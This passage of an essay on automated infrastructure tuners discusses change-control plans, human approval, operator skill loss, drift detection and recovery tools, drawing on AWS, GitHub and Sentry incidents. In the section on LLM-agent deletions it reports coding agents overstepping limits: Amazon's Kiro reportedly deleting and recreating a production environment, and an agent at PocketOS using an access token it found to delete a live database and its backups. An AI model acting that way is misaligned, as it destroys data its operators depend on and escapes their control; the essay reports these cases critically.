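The same rule would be useful for tuners. Suppose the shop lets its tuner raise the cache by up to 10 percent of the current value at a time. Eight increases of 10 percent would take it from 12 gigabytes to 25.7, although each one stayed within the 10 percent limit. If the limit were instead 25 percent above the approved baseline, the tuner would have to stop at 15 gigabytes.

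Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, which may partly explain the low use.

### A change plan for infrastructure

A change plan would suit infrastructure in some ways. Operators of OPPerTune already choose which settings it may change and within what ranges, which covers part of the description of modifications. A plan for the shop's cache tuner might look like this:

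| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The database forces its log to disk at every commit, and at least 6 GB of memory stays free |
| May vary | The cache, between 8 and 24 GB |
| Test before approval | Replay queries from a sale with caches of 8, 16 and 24 GB, and run the nightly reporting job at each size |
| Check after each change | 99 percent of checkout queries finish within 200 milliseconds, or the cache returns to 12 GB |
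| Needs a new approval | A wider range, a different objective, a new version of the tuner or database, or a different type of machine |

With this plan, an auditor could use a program to check from the logs whether the cache stayed between 8 and 24 gigabytes, whether the tuner reversed every change that failed the check, and whether anyone altered the tuner without a new approval. These questions would replace "Who approved 20 gigabytes?"

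A medical device maker tests each new version before releasing it, but a tuner may choose a new value every few minutes, so the shop would have to test the range instead of each value. This is manageable for one setting but quickly becomes impractical for several. With ten settings, testing every combination of the lowest and highest values takes 1,024 trials, or about three weeks at 30 minutes each.

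Those trials could still miss a bad combination in the middle of the ranges, or one that runs well on the test machine but badly on others. A plan for a live system therefore needs to include continuous checks as well as tests before approval.

Separate plans for separate controllers can also conflict. The shop might approve 4 to 20 copies of its checkout service in the autoscaler's plan and 0.5 to 0.9 processor cores per copy in another tuner's plan. The two controllers could then set 4 copies with 0.5 cores each, a total of 2 cores, while staying within both plans. If the service needs at least 5.9 cores, the shop must set that minimum for the total and make one person or program responsible for enforcing it.

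The FDA also reviews a device maker's plan independently, whereas an infrastructure team might write and approve its own. The team could then set the ranges so wide that the tuner never goes outside them. A reviewer from outside the team, such as the engineer responsible for disaster recovery, would be more likely to notice that a range leaves no room for a failover.

The plan is still better than a conventional audit for a tuner with a few well-understood settings, because it gives the auditor something definite to check. It is less convincing for a tuner like AgenticDB, which can change nearly every setting of a database and its operating system, because nobody could test more than a tiny part of what the plan would allow.

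### Should a person approve every change?

Requiring a person to approve every change would restore the audit's missing second step. Each live value would have a name and a date beside it, and the person named would be accountable for it. The approver might also know things that the tuner doesn't measure. An engineer who saw a proposal to stop forcing the log to disk could reject it before the shop lost any orders.

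In their guidance, CISA and its partners give similar reasons for involving people in decisions about operational technology. Operators can supply context and catch errors, and taking part keeps them in practice for emergencies. When an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those recommendations through the organisation's existing process for approving changes.

The main objection to having people approve every change is the amount of work. Reviewing 288 changes a day at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours. People under that pressure are likely to approve almost everything, and the resulting record would look like careful oversight to an auditor. Such a record could be worse than having no approvals, because the auditor might not look any further.

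Waiting for approval may also make a controller respond too late. If customers arrive suddenly and the autoscaler has to wait ten minutes for an engineer, the service may be overloaded the whole time. For a similar reason, NERC deliberately set no deadline for authorisation in CIP-010-5, so that a company can make an urgent change during an emergency repair and authorise it afterwards.

An approver also doesn't always have useful knowledge to add. An engineer can see that turning off the forced write is dangerous, but probably can't judge whether a 20-gigabyte cache is better than an 18-gigabyte one, whereas the tuner has measurements of both.

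Individual approval is most justified when a change is rare, hard to reverse or outside the tested range. Deleting a database copy meets the first two conditions, and moving to a new type of machine may meet all three. A person should also approve any change to the tuner's objective, permitted settings or limits, because one such decision affects thousands of later values. Routine changes within a tested range are better left to automatic checks, but an engineer should regularly examine a few in detail, some chosen at random and others because they came close to a limit.

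## What happens when operators have to take over?

Engineers who leave routine changes to software still have to take over when the software fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes taking over harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but her argument applies to any system that normally runs itself.

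Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation. By then something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice.

Bainbridge argues that operators can lose their control skills when they stop using them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. Someone who was once experienced but has only watched a screen for years may do the same. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections.

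Another problem is that operators may not know the system's current condition when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for that.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. At the online shop, an engineer who tuned the database for years might remember that a large cache once left the nightly reporting job short of memory, but one who joined after the automatic tuner took over may never have changed the cache size.

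Watching the automation is also hard, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has no good way to check those decisions as it makes them.

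Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the shop's growing catalogue slows the database a little each month, and the tuner adds 1 gigabyte to the cache each time. Response times stay flat for a year while the cache grows from 12 gigabytes to its limit of 24. Then they rise, and an engineer who watched only response times sees a sudden failure. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also report unusual movements. Here, an alert when the cache passed 20 gigabytes would have given the team four months' warning.

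### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that automation caused and could not repair. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. The Planner regularly produces a plan that assigns traffic to load balancers, the machines that spread requests among servers. Three independent copies of the Enactor apply the plans.

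On the night of 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
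4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every numerical address disappeared from the entry.

As in the controller conflicts described earlier, neither program was designed to produce the empty entry. The entry left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

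The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes later. By 1:15 a.m. they had made temporary fixes that restored some internal services, including tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

Other automated systems then failed. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a "lease" on each physical server, and many leases had expired during the outage. The program that manages the leases tried to renew so many that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to its queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures before limiting new work and restarting some of the program's machines, which cleared the problem by 5:28 a.m.

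New virtual machines could start again, but a backlog delayed their network connections. Automatic health checks therefore failed for some healthy load balancers, and the system repeatedly removed them and put them back. It also began shifting traffic away from whole sites, which took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic failover, and the healthy capacity returned. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although the original fault took less than three hours to fix.

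This was conventional automation, in which programs followed rules that engineers had written. AWS's account mentions no language model or learning tuner. The account supports Bainbridge's point that people have to handle the cases designers did not foresee. It doesn't describe the engineers' skills or training, so it can't show whether lack of practice slowed them down.

### Deletions by LLM agents

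AWS had a much smaller interruption in December 2025, and its cause is in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change.

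Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and Amazon said no customers contacted it about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Afterwards, it required a second person's review for access to live systems.

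Both explanations of the December incident can be true. The permissions made a deletion possible, and according to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to carry one out. Amazon's public reply disputes the cause but doesn't address the reported deletion. Amazon told reporters it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one incident can't show whether they are.

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, did more lasting damage. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its login credentials in April 2026. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The company had restored only part of its data when the newspaper reported the case.

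The reported deletions at AWS and PocketOS were single harmful actions rather than settings that drifted over months, so they are poor evidence about tuners. They are still relevant to operators who have to take over, because an agent with enough access can destroy the backups needed for recovery.

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed an incident in which an engineer on its retail site made a mistaken change after following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the error affect more than it should have.

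### Hochstein's forecast

Some engineers want LLM agents to be the first to respond to every incident. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents investigate alerts, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects the agents to succeed in many cases. (Hochstein also wrote the analysis of Slack's 2021 outage mentioned earlier.)

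He worries about an incident that is too difficult for the agents but in which they don't stop to ask for help. They try to repair the system, make it worse, and try again. People get involved late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

At the shop, this could begin with a slow query in a new release. An agent detects that checkout is slow and raises the number of copies of the service from 11 to 16. Each copy opens 20 database connections, so the service now needs 320, but the database allows only 300. Some requests fail. The agent restarts the copies that report errors, and they all try to reconnect at once. An engineer who joins at this point sees a shortage of connections, which the agent caused, and has to work back to the slow query.

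Hochstein argues that a controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of fault, and that this complexity makes its behavior harder for people to predict. He points to a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways people would not have expected. He doesn't give an example of the infrastructure failure he predicts.

Conventional automation has already produced parts of this situation. The AWS engineers had to switch off a failover system that was removing healthy capacity. On 23 September 2026, planned maintenance failed on a main database at GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident*, automated recovery switched to another database, after which several of the copies could not resume synchronising. Errors continued for about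 three hours and some delays for 21 hours. The automatic switch may still have prevented something worse, since the main database was already in trouble.

Tane says agents will call a person when they meet something new. That depends on the agent recognising that it can't handle the situation. A fixed limit would be safer. For example, after two attempted repairs, the agent could lose permission to make changes and a person could get a list of what it did.

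### GitHub's autoscaling failure

GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026 lasted more than seven and a half hours. According to GitHub (2026), it began when traffic reached a new peak. Each copy of a GitHub service has a sidecar, a helper program that handles its network traffic. A sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests, but the autoscaler did not add capacity because its policy measured the load on the service, not the sidecar.

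The overload spread to several load balancers and then to the system that checks users' identities. Programs that received no answer tried again, which added to the load. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes GitHub's figures for one service: a bug in a popular code editor raised its traffic from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. The engineers moved traffic to another data centre, cut the number of retries, stopped the overloaded load balancers and blocked some requests. Then they let traffic back in gradually.

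Tsai (2026), in *GitHub Outage*, quotes a different explanation from GitHub's Vlad Fedorov, who called the outage a capacity failure and said that no code or configuration change had caused it. Both explanations could be true if the policy was already faulty and only the traffic changed. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. A tool that looked for configuration drift could therefore have found nothing wrong on the day of the outage.

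In *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, Hochstein says he is not surprised that the policy was wrong. Every service behaves differently under load, so each needs its own policy, and the team that writes it usually knows more about the service than about autoscaling. Only a load test can really check the policy. But Hochstein warns against treating the faulty policy as the whole explanation. Large systems always contain faults like this and mostly keep running, so how the policy, the retries and the load balancers affected one another matters at least as much.

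The case shows that an autoscaler can fail because people gave it the wrong measurement. People wrote the policy, and its defect was easy to explain afterwards, so the case is not an example of a tuner choosing a value that people couldn't explain.

### The outages of November 2026

Several American institutions had outages in November 2026, and some early reactions blamed AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes a less direct connection, in which AI models are finding security flaws very quickly and companies are hurrying to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to outages at banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency.

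Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, cite a security firm's count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A cybersecurity specialist told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

The causes of the individual outages are less certain. WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, which carries an ABC News report, quotes officials who called the outages separate events. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug". Work to replace copper cables flooded an older system with data before the nationwide halt to flights on 13 November. One professor complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

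These reports show what can happen when software finds work faster than people can do it safely, though none of them involves a tuner or a setting that a machine chose. A team that had to review hundreds of a tuner's changes a day would be under similar pressure.

### A setting that took weeks to explain

A case at Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, comes closer than the earlier incidents to being caused by a tuned value that nobody understood. *How one quadratic webhook handler pinned our autoscaler at its ceiling* describes an internal Sentry service that normally ran about 32 copies. One day the autoscaler raised it to the maximum of 256 and kept it there for hours. Outside traffic had only doubled, and the engineers needed weeks to find out why the number of copies had risen eightfold.

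The operators suspected the autoscaler first, because they had recently changed it. It used five measurements, any one of which could make it add copies. One was how busy the busiest servers were. Adding copies didn't make those servers less busy, so the autoscaler kept adding more. It also added copies much faster than it removed them. It added four every 90 seconds but removed only two every two and a half minutes, after a five-minute wait. At those rates, going from 32 copies to 256 takes 84 minutes, and coming back takes nearly five hours.

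Changing these rules helped only a little. AI tools sped up parts of the search but also led to several dead ends. The engineers made progress when they counted internal requests by type. The total had looked flat, but one fairly resource-intensive type had increased about tenfold in a week.

Three bugs in another part of the system combined to cause the problem. A four-year-old error had attached more than 2,000 unrelated customer installations to one shared record. A later fix caused that record to receive far more messages. A third bug made the number of lookups grow with the square of the number of installations, so one message could lead to millions of requests. After a colleague corrected the code, the service returned almost to its normal size.

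For weeks, a live system ran with a value that software had chosen and nobody could explain. But people had set the maximum of 256, and the engineers eventually found the reason for it. Response times stayed normal for most of the period. The autoscaler may have hidden the fault in the way Bainbridge described, because the extra copies could absorb the unnecessary requests.

Worse cases might never become public. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of a service. A tuned setting that makes one service 20 percent slower would not qualify. A team can also restore the old value, see the service recover and close the case without learning why the new value failed.

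Published accounts are often too short to reveal this kind of cause. Hochstein notes that GitHub's first account of the August outage left out how the engineers diagnosed it, and that such details usually stay in internal reports. If a tuner's setting could no longer handle the load, a company might also reasonably report a "misconfiguration" or a "capacity failure", and readers would not learn that software had chosen the setting.

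Bainbridge noticed a similar gap in 1983. People who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, because some kinds of error were more likely to be reported than others and investigators could disagree about where an error began. The dispute over Kiro is a recent example of such disagreement. Serious failures of this kind may also be rare, since many tuners work within fixed ranges and some undo changes that make performance worse. Public reports aren't enough to tell whether these failures are rare or companies just don't describe them.

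### The outages that automation prevents

People also cause outages when they run systems by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes one from February 2017. An authorised employee, following an established procedure, entered part of a command incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended.

Operators sometimes have to take over because a system has too little automation. On 26 August 2026, a burst of work overloaded a database at GitHub. GitHub had no automatic way to slow incoming work when the database was under strain, so engineers did it by hand. They first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully, and recovery was slow. The incident lasted almost three hours, and GitHub plans to automate the limiting of incoming work.

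Automation is also the only practical way to do some tasks. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of directory entries, which AWS must change whenever it adds capacity or hardware fails. At Google, jobs ran out of memory less often after Autopilot began setting their limits.

Incident reports are a biased sample because a fault that automation repairs rarely produces one. Suppose a shop's systems develop 1,000 faults a year. If engineers fixed 99 percent of them before customers noticed, the shop would have 10 outages. If automation fixed 99.8 percent, the shop would have two. The public might hear about those two outages but not about the 998 faults the automation fixed.

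Automation can reduce the number of outages but increase the total time offline. If a system had 10 one-hour outages without automation and two seven-hour outages with it, because nobody was used to running the system by hand, automation would have raised the total from 10 hours to 14. These numbers are invented, but to make the same comparison with real ones, an operator would need to record how often the automation fails and how long people take to recover the system afterward.

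### Keeping operators in practice

Manual methods can still work if an organisation has kept them available. In November 2026, Delta Air Lines' automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance broke down. According to Yeni Şafak's *US intelligence chief warns of more tech outages during upgrades*, staff used manual workarounds to get flights out safely. Flights to Atlanta, the airline's main hub, were delayed by nearly an hour on average.

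Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She accepted that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Training should therefore teach general ways of investigating a problem, and the instructor can choose a fault the trainee doesn't know about. Written procedures aren't enough, because operators have to fill in whatever the procedures leave out.

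The shop could run a monthly exercise on a copy of its database. One engineer would introduce a fault, such as a missing index, and another would switch the tuner off and try to bring response times back below 200 milliseconds. The exercise would also show whether the design document contains what a person needs to run the system.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. If the shop's tuner fails once every two years and four engineers take turns on call, each will face a real failure about once every eight years.

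## How can the documents and the running system be brought back into agreement?

An engineer who takes over from a tuner has to work from the system's documents, so the team needs to keep them accurate while the tuner is running. The team first has to find where the documents and the running system differ. For each difference, it can restore the declared value, write the live value into the files, have the tuner propose a change to the files, or document the tuner's rule and limits instead of the value.

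### Finding the differences

A program can detect drift only if it has something to compare the live system with. AWS warns that an approved baseline kept in a wiki or in someone's command history is no use for this.

The comparison also misses any setting that the program doesn't read. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) describes Archer, which compares a written model of an application with the live Kubernetes cluster. It reports mismatches but changes neither side. Archer reads the number of copies of a service but not the processor allowance of each copy. At the online shop, the files declare 4 copies with 0.5 cores each, and a tuner has moved the live service to 11 copies with 0.9 cores each. Archer would report the change in the number of copies but not the change in cores per copy.

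Some reported differences are not drift. In one of Mamatin and Salov's tests, a field contained a path in the written model but Archer's default value in the model Archer built from the cluster, so the two didn't match even though nothing in the cluster had changed.

A reading can also be wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a check that looks up a machine's network address in a table and tests whether anything at that address replies. If someone has reassigned the addresses since the table was written, a different machine may reply, and an agent relying on the check will conclude that the first machine is healthy.

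RIVA, a system of two LLM agents, guards against a wrong result from one tool by requiring two different checks of the same property. One agent reads the infrastructure files and picks a property, such as whether a server is reachable. The other chooses and runs a command, then adds the result and an interpretation to a shared history. The first agent can't reach a conclusion until the history contains results from two different tools, since two unrelated tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. For the shop's cache, one check could read the setting from the database and another could measure how much memory the database is using.

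Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that runs cloud applications, introduces faults and asks agents to detect, locate or explain them. When they made a monitoring tool return an empty reply, a single agent completed 27.3 percent of the tasks and RIVA completed 50.0 percent. When all the tools worked, the single agent completed 28.0 percent and RIVA 43.8 percent.

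These tasks were incident diagnosis, which is only a stand-in for comparing a system with its files. An empty reply is also easier to recognise as a fault than a plausible wrong number. RIVA did better with a faulty tool than with sound ones, so the results may depend partly on which information the agents happened to ignore. When the agents had to make three different checks instead of two, success fell to zero, because the benchmark didn't include three ways to check the same thing and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

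A system that fails half its tasks shouldn't decide on repairs by itself. An ordinary comparison program is a better choice for any setting it can read directly, and it could use RIVA's rule of taking two independent readings before anyone acts on a difference.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends mainly on the setting, so one system will often need all four:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
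|---|---|---|
| Restore the declared value | The value is a fixed requirement, such as a firewall rule | It undoes useful changes or fights a tuner |
| Write the live value into the files | Someone made a lasting change that the team wants to keep | It makes a mistake or a trial value official |
| Have the tuner propose a change | The best value changes slowly, as with a database cache | Reviewers approve proposals without reading them |
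| Document the rule and limits | The value has to follow the load, as with the number of copies | A rebuild has no value to start from |

### Restoring the declared state

*Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) defines GitOps as describing a whole system in a Git repository and having an automated process make the deployed system match. Argo CD and Flux both do this for Kubernetes.

Such tools do less by default than the definition suggests. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, automatic syncing normally responds to changes in the repository but not to changes in the live cluster. Argo CD undoes live changes only if a team turns on a separate option, self-healing, and it does so after a five-second delay. Another option controls whether it deletes resources that are no longer in the repository. While automatic syncing is on, engineers can't use Argo CD's rollback function,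 so they have to reverse a bad change in the repository.

Restoration works well for a firewall rule. If an engineer opens a port during an emergency and forgets to close it, self-healing closes it within seconds. (It would also close the port while the engineer still needed it, so the team needs a way to suspend self-healing during an incident.)

Restoring a tuned setting to its documented value can cause an outage. Suppose the shop has a sale that needs 5.9 cores, but the repository still declares 4 copies with 0.5 cores each. Argo CD resets the service to that size. All four copies are fully busy, so the autoscaler's formula raises the number to 7. Five seconds later, Argo CD cuts it back to 4. The autoscaler raises it again at its next check, and the cycle repeats for as long as the sale lasts. The new copies may not finish starting before Argo CD removes them. This loop occurred in a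 Red Hat support case, where Argo CD kept resetting a service to one copy.

A team should therefore decide which fields belong to a tuner before it switches on self-healing, and exempt those fields.

The declared state can also change without anyone on the team editing it. Argo CD's best-practice guide describes files that include content from another repository without naming a version. When someone updates that repository, what the files declare changes too. An automatic tool could then change the live system to match a declaration that nobody on the team has read. Naming an exact version prevents this.

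### Writing the live state into the files

NSYNC, the system that Yang and colleagues built to write out-of-band changes back into Terraform files, uses a language model but never tests its work on the live system. It works as follows:

1. NSYNC reads the cloud provider's activity log. It discards requests that only read information, repeated attempts at the same request, and details such as timestamps.
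2. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The names of requests can mislead. Amazon's "CreateTags", for example, only updates an existing resource.
3. NSYNC groups the requests by resource and works out what has lasted. If someone attached a disk to a server and later detached it, the two requests cancel out. If someone created a server and then changed it five times, NSYNC keeps only the creation and looks up the details later.
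4. An agent edits the Terraform files to include the lasting changes.
5. The agent asks for a report of any resources that still differ from the files and where they appear in the code. It also reviews its own edits for unnecessary changes. Both checks are read-only, and the agent repeats them as it revises the patch.
6. After a success, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

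The report in the fifth step matters most. An ordinary Terraform plan lists the steps that would undo the live changes, and in the tests this led a general-purpose agent to conclude wrongly that it could fix the drift by applying the old files. On one project, NSYNC succeeded within three tries in 98 percent of cases with the report and 60 percent without it.

Yang and colleagues introduced 372 cases of drift into five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They based most of the changes on Amazon's operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for a server. They made each change by deploying an altered copy of the project's files, so they had a correct answer to compare with each patch.

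NSYNC's first patch was correct in 80 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a general-purpose agent using the same language model. At least one of the first three patches was correct in 97 percent of cases for NSYNC and 71 percent for the other agent. The experiment had known answers for identifying the correct patch, but a team with a live system would not, so the first-try figure is a better guide to how much review the team would need to do. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and a current one might do better.

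Reviewers also can't assume a patch is correct just because Terraform accepts it. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a security rule required encrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a patch that was valid Terraform, but it changed whether the server had a public internet address and left the disks unencrypted. NSYNC's comparison with the live system should catch a mistake like this, because the address setting in the files would no longer match the live one. It wouldn't catch a live value that was already wrong, because the files would match it.

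### What counts as an intended change?

Yang and colleagues say the aim of reading the log is to find the intended change. NSYNC treats every lasting change as one the team wants to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. The team can ask an engineer what a change was for, but may have nobody to ask about a change a tuner made.

The log might show that the shop's autoscaler set the checkout service to 7 copies, then 12, then 11. Writing 11 into the files would be correct only until the load changed. The engineers installed the autoscaler to keep processor use near 60 percent, and the files already contain that target. The best patch could be to delete the number of copies from the files and keep the target.

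A value that persists may also be left over from a trial, as can happen with SelfTune's intervals, and the activity log would not show this. If a tuner had turned off the database's forced writes to disk, recording the change in the files would give official status to a setting the engineers never meant to allow.

The team has to ask what people wanted from the tuner, which may not be recorded in any log. The same problem arises with networks. *Automatic Inference of High-Level Network Intents by Mining Forwarding Patterns* (Kheradmand, 2020) describes Anime, a tool that observes how a network forwards traffic and infers a set of possible intents that best describe the observations. Someone still has to confirm that those intents match what the operators wanted.

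It is easier to record the reason for a change before making it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that systems like NSYNC act only after the files and the cloud have diverged. Their system, CloudWeaver, checks agents' requests for conflicts before passing them to the cloud provider. It also keeps a history of who changed each resource, how and why.

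Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of one agent trying to delete a virtual machine permanently while another tries to delete and recreate it. Each agent retries or adapts when it gets an error, so the timing of their requests determines whether the machine exists at the end. If the first error message included the conflicting goal, the agents could revise their plans. Li, Liu and colleagues have only early results for CloudWeaver. A tuner's recorded reason for a change would also need to include the objective and the measurements used, because "improve performance" would explain almost nothing.

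### Having the tuner propose changes

A tuner can avoid causing drift by submitting its changes to the configuration files instead of making them on the live system. It tests values on a copy of the system, then proposes one with the measurements that support it. Automatic tests and a reviewer check the proposal, and the usual deployment tool applies it. The declared and actual state then change together, and the repository records who approved the new value.

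This is too slow for the number of copies, which has to follow the load from minute to minute, but it suits the database cache much better. At 30 minutes per trial, a tuner could test 336 configurations a week on a copy of the shop's database and still submit only one proposal every Monday. The shop could also require the new value to beat the current one in several repeated tests, so that engineers don't spend time reviewing proposals that only reflect random variation.

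Argo CD's guide recommends keeping configuration in a separate repository from the program's source code. One reason is to prevent an endless loop, which occurs if every commit starts a build and every build commits a configuration change to the same repository. A separate repository also makes the history of configuration changes easier to read, though a tuner that commits every few minutes would undo that benefit.

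A proposal is easier to judge if it states what would get worse. A reviewer who reads "Raise the cache from 12 to 16 gigabytes, which leaves 4 gigabytes less for other programs" has a reason to ask whether the nightly reporting job will still have enough memory. Busy reviewers may still approve such proposals without much thought.

### Documenting the rule and its limits

For a value that changes with the load, the files can record its limits and how a controller chooses it, instead of a fixed number. The team then checks whether the live value is within those limits. For example, if the files allow 8 to 15 copies, running 11 is correct and running 20 is drift.

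The documented rule is accurate only while the controller stays the same. *KYA* (2026) warns that a one-line edit to an LLM agent's instructions can change its behaviour without leaving a trace in ordinary monitoring. KYA calculates a fingerprint from 18 fields, including the agent's instructions, tools, model and access level, and keeps a dated history of them. A change to any field changes the fingerprint, and an operator reviews the change. KYA can't detect when a provider changes the model without changing its name.

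Limits are harder to write down if nobody remembers them. Researchers have worked on this problem for computer networks, where years of changes can leave operators unsure what their own configuration guarantees.

### Recovering a specification from a live network

*Config2Spec* (Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that works out a network's guarantees from its configuration. One operator the researchers spoke to wanted to use it to understand old configurations, because short-term fixes often remain long after the engineer who made them has left.

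Config2Spec looks for four kinds of policy: traffic from a router can reach a destination, cannot reach it, always passes through a particular router on the way, or is spread over at least two paths. The operator specifies how many links may fail at once, and Config2Spec finds every such policy that would still hold.

Checking every policy against every combination of failures would take too long on a large network, so Config2Spec samples some combinations, calculates where traffic would go, and discards any policy that doesn't hold. This quickly removes most of the false policies. A slower program then proves or disproves the rest. For a network of 158 routers, the process took between 43 minutes and about 14 hours, depending on the number of failures and the routing method.

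The specification that Config2Spec produces describes what the configuration guarantees, which may not be what the operators wanted. In one of Birkner and colleagues' examples, a filter on one link blocks traffic from a router to a certain destination. If that link fails, the traffic takes another route and gets through, so Config2Spec leaves this isolation out of the specification when it allows for one failed link. An operator who installed the filter to isolate the router would have to notice that the policy was missing.

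Birkner and colleagues also tried Config2Spec on a real configuration of Internet2, an American research network. The configuration covered 10 routers and had more than 90,000 lines, some of which they had to remove because the underlying tools couldn't process them. Config2Spec took 30 minutes to find 3,339 policies that would hold despite up to three link failures.

A specification can be longer than the configuration it describes. *Network Specification Mining With High Fidelity, Scalability, and Readability*, by Kang, Zhang and colleagues, reports a network with about 20,000 lines of configuration and more than 50,000 statements about which parts could reach which others. Their tool, NetMiner, makes the specification about a hundred times shorter by combining similar statements. For example, if three sources can reach two destinations in every combination but one, it produces a general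 rule and an exception instead of five separate statements.

NetMiner also accounts for physical cables and switches. Two routes that look separate on a logical map may run through the same switch, so a single failure could disable both.

Another tool, SpecLens, works out limits for individual settings. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that has to cover a block of 65,536 private addresses but covers about 16.8 million. SpecLens would show that the rule may take any value that includes the smaller block, so an engineer would know it could be narrower. In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, such explanations raised accuracy by 52 percent and reduced the time taken by 23 percent.

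SpecLens calculates the limits for each setting with everything else held constant. Two changes that are safe separately can therefore be unsafe together, as with the number and size of the shop's copies. SpecLens can calculate a joint limit for several settings, but an engineer has to know which ones to include.

These tools would not find the limits for the shop's checkout service, because they mainly analyse where traffic can go. NetMiner has little support for requirements such as a minimum speed, and SpecLens does not cover performance. The shop has to get its limits from load tests and the people who run the service.

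### A sample record

Here is a record that the shop might keep for the checkout service. The measurements are invented, but the numbers of copies and cores come from the earlier example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | The autoscaler keeps processor use near 60 percent. The size tuner reduces the time within which 99 percent of requests finish. |
| Limits | 8 to 15 copies, with 0.8 to 1.0 cores each |
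| Reasons for the limits | The smallest combination provides 6.4 cores, and a sale needs 5.9. Each copy opens 20 database connections, and the database allows 300. |
| Current values | 11 copies with 0.9 cores each, or 9.9 cores in total |
| Time | 27 November 2026, 14:00, during a sale |
| Tuner version | Size tuner 3.2, with a fingerprint of its settings, and the version of Kubernetes that runs the autoscaler |
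| Evidence | A replay of sale traffic on 20 November. With 11 copies, 99 percent of requests finished within 180 milliseconds at 0.9 cores and 450 milliseconds at 0.5. |
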